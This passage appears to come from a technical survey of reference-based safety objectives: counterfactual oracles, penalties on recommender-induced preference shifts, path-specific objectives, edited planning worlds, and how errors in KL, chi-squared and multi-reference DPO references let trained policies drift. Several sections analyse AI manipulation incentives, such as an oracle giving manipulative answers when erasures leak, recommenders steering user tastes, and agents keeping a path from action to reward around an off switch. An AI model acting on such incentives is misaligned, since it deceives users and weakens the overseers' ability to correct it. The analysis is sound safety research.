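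In a random "erasure", the oracle's answer stays hidden from everyone, and an automatic checker later compares it with what happened. The oracle earns reward only in these cases. Otherwise, its episode ends with no reward before people see the answer. With a suitable scoring rule, the oracle's best answer is the expected outcome given an erasure, which serves as an estimate of what would happen if nobody saw the answer.

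Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. Without a published prediction, the profits ranged from 0 to 25. Publishing a prediction changed a company's profit to 70% of its original value plus 60% of the prediction. The network's error fell to zero when its predictions were erased instead of published, but its published predictions stayed wrong. For a company that would earn 6 without a published prediction, the trained network predicts 6, and publishing that prediction raises the profit to 7.8. An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published predictions would have to predict 10.5, the only prediction that would match the resulting profit.

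This gap is harmless for some purposes. If the oracle publishes a correct counterfactual prediction for every company, all profits rise by 30% but the ranking stays the same. A warning is useful because people who read it can prevent the predicted outcome.

The design fails if an erased answer can still affect the world. Suppose an accurate answer earns a reward of 1 during an erasure, while a manipulative one earns 1,000 if anybody reads it and nothing otherwise. The oracle will choose the manipulative answer if the chance of a leak exceeds 1 in 1,000. Making erasures rarer doesn't help, because it lowers the expected reward from both answers by the same factor. A checker that the oracle can manipulate creates a similar incentive.

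The chosen counterfactual can also be the wrong one. If people respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question, the first oracle may predict a world in which they read the second's answer. Asking whether a medical treatment works produces a useful answer only if people test the treatment during erasures.

Erasures also make learning slow. If they occur in 1% of episodes, collecting 1,000 training examples takes about 100,000 questions. In Holtman's version, the blank screen appears only in the planning world, so people never lose an answer. But the learned function must predict how people would react to a blank screen, which they have never seen. He suggests learning from occasions when people received an answer to a different question, and the answer told them nothing about the current one. Without real erasures, designers cannot directly check this extrapolation.

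### Preferences under a random recommender

The items a recommender system shows people can change what they like. A system that maximizes clicks over a long period therefore has an incentive to make people's tastes easier to satisfy. To address this, *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) scores each recommendation by how much it would appeal to the user under three sets of preferences: their current ones, their initial ones, and the "natural" ones they would have developed if the system had shown them random items. The training objective adds up the three scores.

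Ideally, natural preferences would be those of a person who could survey all the available content without a recommender. Nobody can collect data on such a person, so random recommendations serve as a substitute that at least removes the system's influence over what people see.

The preferences are also unobservable, so Carroll and colleagues infer them with a neural network trained on past recommendations and choices, then use the network to simulate users under other recommenders. They have to assume a formula for how likely a person with given preferences is to choose each item.

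They tested the method on simulated users with known true preferences, using 7,500 training histories of ten steps each. The table shows how two recommenders trained on the learned user model scored over ten steps, according to the true preferences and according to the model.

| Recommender | Score | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks only | True | 6.40 | −1.24 | −1.83 |
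| Clicks only | Model's estimate | 6.49 | −0.80 | 1.48 |
| All three terms | True | 5.48 | 5.61 | 4.43 |
| All three terms | Model's estimate | 5.78 | 4.94 | 4.41 |

The full objective did somewhat worse on appeal to current preferences but much better on the other two measures. The learned model was least accurate about the clicks-only system, the one that most needed checking. It estimated that this system's items would have appealed to users whose tastes had developed naturally, when in fact they would have put those users off. The model still ranked the two systems correctly because their scores were far apart, but an error of 3.3 points could easily reverse the ranking of two similar systems.

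Carroll and colleagues also tried a wrong formula for how people choose. The inferred preferences remained close to those of an ideal predictor. The model's errors in predicting choices were a good indicator of how wrong the formula was, which is useful because a company can observe choices. The test measured only how well the model predicted preferences and choices, so it doesn't show how a recommender trained with the wrong formula would behave.

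Earlier recommenders have already influenced real users, so a simulation that starts from today's preferences treats that influence as natural. Carroll and colleagues propose using later behaviour to estimate each user's initial preferences, then simulating from those.

A random feed also influences preferences. In the experiment, preferences under the random feed drifted in the opposite direction from those under the clicks-only system. Drift under a random feed counts as natural, so on a platform with mostly extreme content, drifting towards extremes would count as natural too. Using only initial preferences as the reference would avoid this, but it would reward the system for keeping people's tastes from changing. Carroll and colleagues combine the two references because they don't fully trust either.

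### Removing one path from the objective

A recommender with this objective still has a reason to steer its users, though now towards the reference. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, try to remove that incentive entirely. They call part of the world "delicate" if designers can't easily specify what it should be like and an agent could easily manipulate it for harmful ends. Political beliefs are an example. The agent's score includes the effects of its actions except those that pass through the delicate part. The designers calculate it by imagining that the delicate part develops as it would after a default action, while everything else responds to what the agent actually does.

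In one example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long route gives a reward of 1 and a short route gives 10, but a person blocks the short route, and the agent could push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and takes the short route. If the person's position is delicate and the score holds it at its current value, pushing gains nothing, so the agent takes the long route. If the person falls in by accident, their current position is the river, so the agent takes the short route and has no reason to pull them out.

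Holtman's input terminal planner fits this pattern. The terminal's signal is the delicate part, and the planning world fixes the signal's effect on the reward at its current value.

Farquhar and colleagues give three ways to estimate how the delicate part would develop. The most principled is to simulate a trusted default policy, but choosing that policy raises the same questions as choosing an inaction policy. Designers can also use a rule for how the delicate part usually changes, or hold it fixed. Experiments alone can't estimate effects over more than one time step, because they would need a user who saw the new recommendations but whose preferences developed as if they had seen the default ones, so designers also need a simulator or further assumptions.

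A wrong estimate doesn't bring back the incentive to manipulate, as long as the estimate doesn't depend, even indirectly, on the agent's action. Suppose the designers in the ice cream example wrongly fix the person's position as the river. The agent keeps trying the blocked short route and never arrives, but it still has no reason to push anyone. The power cut in the off-switch example is a more dangerous error, because it leaves a path from the agent's action to its reward. Designers can tolerate some inaccuracy in the values they put into an edited world, but they need to be much surer that they have cut every such path.

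Farquhar and colleagues also tested their objective on a simulated platform with ten types of user and ten types of article, where users become more interested in whatever they see. Training with any of the three estimates slowed the change in preferences compared with ordinary training, without meaningful loss of accuracy. Simulating a random default policy did slightly better than the other two. Preferences still drifted, as they did even when the recommendations were random.

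Removing the incentive is therefore enough only if the agent's unintended effects are harmless. Farquhar and colleagues call this condition stability and consider it hard to prove. If the articles that interest people most also radicalize them, a recommender with no incentive to change their beliefs will still radicalize them. Carroll and colleagues' objective could discourage this, provided the reference preferences are less extreme.

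### Real dangers in a false world

An agent that plans in a false world may neglect real dangers. A car that needs six time steps to stop but plans only four steps ahead will brake too late. If a crane's off switch never works in its planning world, the crane may swing a load over a crowd, because its plan doesn't account for being stopped halfway. And an agent that plans as if the signal from its input terminal doesn't matter may take the terminal apart for scrap metal.

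Holtman proposes keeping the edits narrow and protecting against their side effects separately. The planning world starts from the agent's best estimate of the real situation, and the learned function should predict everything outside the edit accurately, so the crane still plans around wind and other machinery. He mentions that a more advanced interlock could trigger a prepared shutdown policy instead of making the agent do nothing, which would let the crane lower its load first. To protect the terminal, he would place it far from the paperclip factory and give the agent a cheaper source of metal nearby.

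These measures work only for dangers the designers have thought of. The remedy for the car is a longer horizon, which gives up some of the safety of the short one. Holtman doesn't claim that any edit reduces the risk to zero, and he recommends giving a powerful agent several independent safeguards as well as human oversight.

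## How large an error in the reference becomes under each objective

If a reference gives a harmful event ten times the probability it should, the objective determines how much more often the trained system causes that event. For KL-regularized training, this increase also depends on whether the designer fixes the penalty strength or the total divergence.

### A fixed penalty and a fixed budget

With a fixed penalty strength β, if the reference's odds for an event are off by a factor of ten, the trained policy's odds are also off by a factor of ten, as in the three-action example. A high enough reward makes the event nearly certain with or without the error.

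A KL budget limits the total divergence whatever the reward is. Suppose an event has a reference probability of one in a million, and with a given reward and penalty strength β, the trained policy causes it 76% of the time, at a divergence of 10 nats. If the reference instead gives the event a probability of one in 100,000, the same β leads to 97% and a divergence of 11 nats. A budget of 10 nats would limit the probability to 90%, and getting the same result with a penalty would require a β about 10% larger. A penalty strength and a budget that are equivalent for one reference therefore stop being equivalent when the reference changes.

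The choice of divergence matters even more at a fixed strength. Huang and colleagues consider an objective that subtracts β times the average of π/π_ref over the policy's own answers, which is a chi-squared penalty. Setting the objective's derivative to zero shows that π/π_ref grows linearly with the reward, whereas under a KL penalty it grows exponentially. If β = 0.5 and a very rare answer has a reward of 10 while nearly all others have a reward of 0, the chi-squared penalty makes the rare answer about 11 times as likely as under the reference. The KL penalty multiplies its odds against the ordinary answers by e²⁰, or about 485 million. A tenfold overestimate in the reference still makes the answer about ten times as likely under the chi-squared penalty, but its probability starts far lower than under the KL penalty.

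### What a limit of 10 nats allows

A single family of measures covers the KL divergence, the chi-squared divergence and the quantilizer's cap. The Rényi divergence of order α between distributions P and Q is

D_α(P ‖ Q) = [1/(α − 1)] · ln Σ P(x)^α Q(x)^(1−α).

van Erven and Harremoës (2012), in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, review its properties. As α approaches 1 it becomes the KL divergence. At order 2 it is ln(1 + χ²), and at infinite order it is the log of the largest ratio P(x)/Q(x), which is the quantity a quantilizer limits. The divergence never falls as the order rises, so a limit of 10 nats is strictest at infinite order.

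Now let the reference give some event a probability p, and the trained policy a probability q. Merging all outcomes into two groups, those where the event happens and those where it doesn't, can't increase a Rényi divergence. A policy within the limit must therefore satisfy the limit for these two groups:

- KL: q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln[(1 − q)/(1 − p)] ≤ 10
- order 2: ln[q²/p + (1 − q)²/(1 − p)] ≤ 10
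- ratio cap: q/p ≤ e¹⁰ ≈ 22,026

A policy can reach the largest allowed q by scaling up the probability of every outcome in the event by the same factor and scaling down the probability of everything else. The table shows how likely the event can become.

| Probability under the reference | KL limit | Order-2 limit | Ratio cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 22,026 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 90% | 47% | 22% |
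| 1 in a million | 76% | 15% | 2.2% |
| 1 in a billion | 52% | 0.47% | 0.0022% |

The limits agree in the top row because a policy that always causes the event, and otherwise keeps the reference's proportions, has a divergence of −ln p at every order. Below that row they soon differ widely. For rare events, the maximum q is roughly proportional to p under the ratio cap and to √p under the order-2 limit, but under the KL limit it depends on p only through its logarithm. For a KL limit of 10 nats to hold an event to at most 15%, the reference would have to give it a probability of about 10⁻³⁰. Holding it to 2.2% would require a probability of about 10⁻¹⁹⁹.

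If the event's true probability is one in a million and the reference gives one in 100,000, its maximum probability rises from 76% to 90% under the KL limit, from 15% to 47% at order 2, and from 2.2% to 22% under the ratio cap. The KL limit looks the least sensitive to the error, but at this budget it allows a 76% probability even with a perfect reference.

Tightening the KL limit to about 0.2 nats would hold the probability of the one-in-a-million event to at most 2.2%. The tenfold error then raises that maximum only to 2.9%, so a tight KL limit is robust to this kind of error. But it also blocks most useful change. An action that the reference takes 10% of the time could rise to at most 33%, whereas the ratio cap would let the policy take it every time.

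### Errors that build up over an episode

These limits can also say how far a policy may end up from the trusted policy. Suppose the reference never overstates the trusted policy's probability for any outcome by more than a factor m. Since

ln(π/trusted) = ln(π/reference) + ln(reference/trusted),

and the last term is at most ln m, a policy within b nats of the reference is within b + ln m nats of the trusted policy. The same bound holds at order 2 and for the ratio cap. A tenfold error adds at most 2.3 nats, which seems modest beside a budget of 10.

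The factor m has to hold for whole episodes, though. If a reference overstates the probability of each token in a 1,000-token text by 1%, it overstates the probability of the text by a factor of about 21,000, or 10 nats. On ordinary text, overstatements and understatements largely cancel, but training for reward can favour texts on which they don't. If the reference gives any probability to something the trusted policy never does, m is infinite and the bound is useless. Cohen and colleagues built their pessimistic imitator to exclude this case.

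Estimating m for rare events takes a lot of data. To conclude with 95% confidence that a model causes some event less than once in 100,000 tries, a developer needs about 300,000 samples in which the event never occurs, which may be feasible. To conclude with the same confidence that trusted people cause it less than once in a million tries, the developer needs about three million recorded human decisions in comparable situations, again with no occurrences. Hardly anyone has that many records.

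### Baselines and edited worlds

In an impact measure or a counterfactual planner, an error in the reference changes which behaviour scores highest, and a planner that always takes the best action can switch abruptly from one behaviour to another. In the sushi belt example, somebody always eats the dish if the agent stands by, but the model behind the inaction baseline gives this probability b. The agent receives a penalty of 10 whenever the dish's fate differs from the baseline's, and it loses 1 for the time spent taking the dish off the belt. Its expected loss is 10(1 − b) if it stands by and 10b + 1 if it interferes, so it interferes when b is below 0.45.

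At b = 0.46 the agent behaves perfectly even though the model is badly wrong, but at b = 0.44 the agent takes the dish every time. As in the off-switch example, a test of behaviour can't show how close the agent is to its threshold.

Regularized policies usually respond more gradually to errors in the reference, but a KL budget also comes close to having a threshold. A budget of 10 nats rules out an event with a reference probability of zero, but allows an event with a reference probability of 10⁻³⁰ to happen 15% of the time.

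| Objective | Reference | Justification | Typical error | Effect of the error | Measurable before deployment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL-regularized training | Fine-tuned model | It writes fluently or imitates trusted people | Some probability for things those people never do | Same factor in the odds at fixed β; a budget may allow near certainty anyway | Common errors yes, rare ones hardly |
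| Chi-squared penalty on occupancy | Policy under which the proxy tracks the true reward | The correlation implies a lower bound on true reward | Too few samples to reveal rare harm | The bound fails | Partly, by scoring samples on the true reward |
| DPO | Fine-tuned model | Same as for KL | Ranks recorded pairs wrongly | Weaker correction of those pairs | Yes for the recorded pairs, if the labels are right |
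| Quantilizer | Base distribution | Ordinary actions rarely do harm | Overstates a harmful action m times | The cap on that action rises from 1/q to m/q | Common errors yes, rare ones hardly |
| Impact measure | Default course of events | It separates the agent's effects from other changes | Wrong forecast, or wrong idea of inaction | Interference or excused harm, sometimes abruptly | The forecast partly; the idea of inaction is a judgement |
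| Counterfactual planner | Edited world model | Good plans there are acceptable in reality | A remaining path from action to reward | Nothing up to a threshold, then the full effect | By inspecting the model; behaviour doesn't show the margin |

For most of these objectives, the most damaging errors in the reference are not the easiest to measure. DPO is a partial exception because a developer can compute the reference's margin on every training pair, but these margins give no information about texts outside the dataset.

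### Combining several references

A designer who doubts any single reference can use several. Suppose the references are π₁ to π_K, with weights α₁ to α_K that sum to one, and the objective subtracts β times the weighted sum of the KL divergences to them. The entropy term is the same in each divergence, so

Σ α_k KL(π ‖ π_k) = Σ π(y) ln( π(y) / [π₁(y)^α₁ · … · π_K(y)^α_K] ).

The expression in square brackets is the weighted geometric mean of the references. Let F be its sum over all answers, and let G be the geometric mean divided by F. The penalty is KL(π ‖ G) − ln F. Because F doesn't depend on π, the several KL penalties are equivalent to one KL penalty towards G, and the best policy is G(y) exp(r(y)/β), rescaled to sum to one. Wu and Echarghaoui (2025), in *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs*, credit Aminian and colleagues with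 deriving this exact solution earlier the same year.

G gives an answer zero probability if any reference with a positive weight does, so each such reference can veto an answer. Penalizing the distance from the references' arithmetic average instead lets any one reference allow an answer, because the average is never less than α_k times π_k. A policy that copies reference k exactly is therefore at most ln(1/α_k) nats from the average, or about 0.7 nats with two equal weights. The Bayesian imitator in Cohen and colleagues' theorem is an average of this kind, which is why a single program in the mixture can keep the penalty on a harmful policy small.

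*Multi-Reference Preference Optimization for Large Language Models* (Le, Tran and colleagues, 2025) uses a third way of combining reference policies in a version of DPO called MRPO. To simplify the problem, MRPO optimizes a lower bound on the objective, which leads to the weighted harmonic mean, 1 / Σ(α_k/π_k). The smallest probability dominates this mean, so the mean is close to the minimum that the pessimistic imitator uses.

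Suppose the trusted policy gives an action a probability of 10⁻¹², and the other reference gives it 1%. The table shows the combined probability before rescaling. The last column gives the largest KL divergence a policy can have from the trusted policy if its divergence from the combination is at most 10 nats.

| Combination | Equal weights | 10% weight on the trusted policy | Largest divergence from the trusted policy, equal weights |
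|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.5% | 0.9% | No limit |
| Geometric mean | 10⁻⁷ | 0.1% | 20 nats |
| Harmonic mean | 2 × 10⁻¹² | 10⁻¹¹ | 10.7 nats |
| Minimum | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻¹² | 10 nats |

The geometric mean allows 20 nats because the policy can copy the other reference and use the whole budget to depart from the trusted one. With ten equally weighted references, the figure would be 100 nats. The harmonic mean does much better, although Le and colleagues designed it to combine the strengths of several models, not as a safeguard. Rescaling the combined probabilities to sum to one weakens the last three guarantees, by an amount that grows with the disagreement between the references.

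Disagreement between references also counts against a divergence budget by itself, because no policy can make the weighted sum of divergences smaller than −ln F. Van Erven and Harremoës relate −ln F to the Rényi divergence between two references. If F is 0.99 for each token and the tokens are independent, the minimum for a 1,000-token text is just over 10 nats, so no policy can satisfy a 10-nat budget.

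Geometric averaging reduces errors that are independent. If four references each typically misstate an answer's probability by a factor of 10, independently of one another, their geometric mean is typically off by a factor of about 3. But models that learned from the same web text or the same raters are likely to assign too much probability to the same answers, and averaging does not reduce the errors they share.

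Many training methods already use two references, keeping the policy near both the starting model and its own latest version. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) points out that researchers have paid little attention to the trade-off between the two, and proposes one regularizer that balances them. The formula for G gives the effect of this balance when both penalties are KL penalties. If the starting model has weight a and each round reaches its optimum, the log ratio between the policy and the starting model becomes (1 − a) times its previous value plus r/β, up to a constant. It settles at r/(aβ), the optimum for a single penalty of strength aβ towards the starting model. With a = 0.1, that penalty is only a tenth as strong as β. If a is zero, as with repeated resets, the policy never settles near the starting model.

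### Experiments with several references

Le and colleagues report that MRPO generalized better than single-reference DPO on preference data and tests such as GSM8K and TruthfulQA. But according to Wu and Echarghaoui, the published MRPO code supports only two references, and Aminian and colleagues also ran experiments with only two.

*SALSA* averages the parameters of two fine-tuned models to make a single reference. This lets the trained policy move further in KL divergence, and the method achieved higher rewards and better robustness with Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2B. The higher rewards alone are weak evidence that the reference is better, because a policy that can move further can usually raise its reward even when the reward is wrong. Averaging parameters also differs from all the ways of averaging probabilities above, so none of the guarantees in the table apply.

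In a larger comparison, Wu and Echarghaoui trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on 5,000 preference pairs from each of two datasets, UltraFeedback and SafeRLHF, with seven references of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They tested MRPO, a simpler method that adds up separate DPO losses, and several new ways of setting the weights. For six of the seven references, ordinary DPO with that reference alone ranked held-out SafeRLHF pairs more accurately than every method that combined references. On UltraFeedback, only one combination had a higher average than the single references, and only slightly. The paper also lists that method among those that failed to train on UltraFeedback, so its result there is doubtful. Le and colleagues' original weighting broke down numerically on UltraFeedback within five batches.

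Part of the failure came from the weights. Le and colleagues give a reference more weight when its log probabilities for the two answers in a pair differ more, whichever answer has the higher probability. Wu and Echarghaoui tried a version of this rule that measures the differences on separate validation data. Most of the weight went to Phi-3 Medium, the most confident reference and the most often wrong, and the result was about as poor as with Phi-3 alone. Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy, as with the imitation policies in robotics, and weights based on each reference's accuracy worked better.

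Wu and Echarghaoui conclude that the reference is mainly a check on grammar and coherence, and that one reference is enough. They compare it to ridge regression, which stabilizes coefficients by pulling them towards zero, even though nobody believes zero is the right answer. Their evidence is limited because they trained one small model for a single pass through the data, didn't tune β fully, and chose references of similar quality. Liu, Liu and Cohan, who did tune β, found that the reference noticeably affected their models' answers. Accuracy on recorded pairs also can't show whether a second reference would have prevented a rare harmful answer, which is the main safety reason for wanting one.
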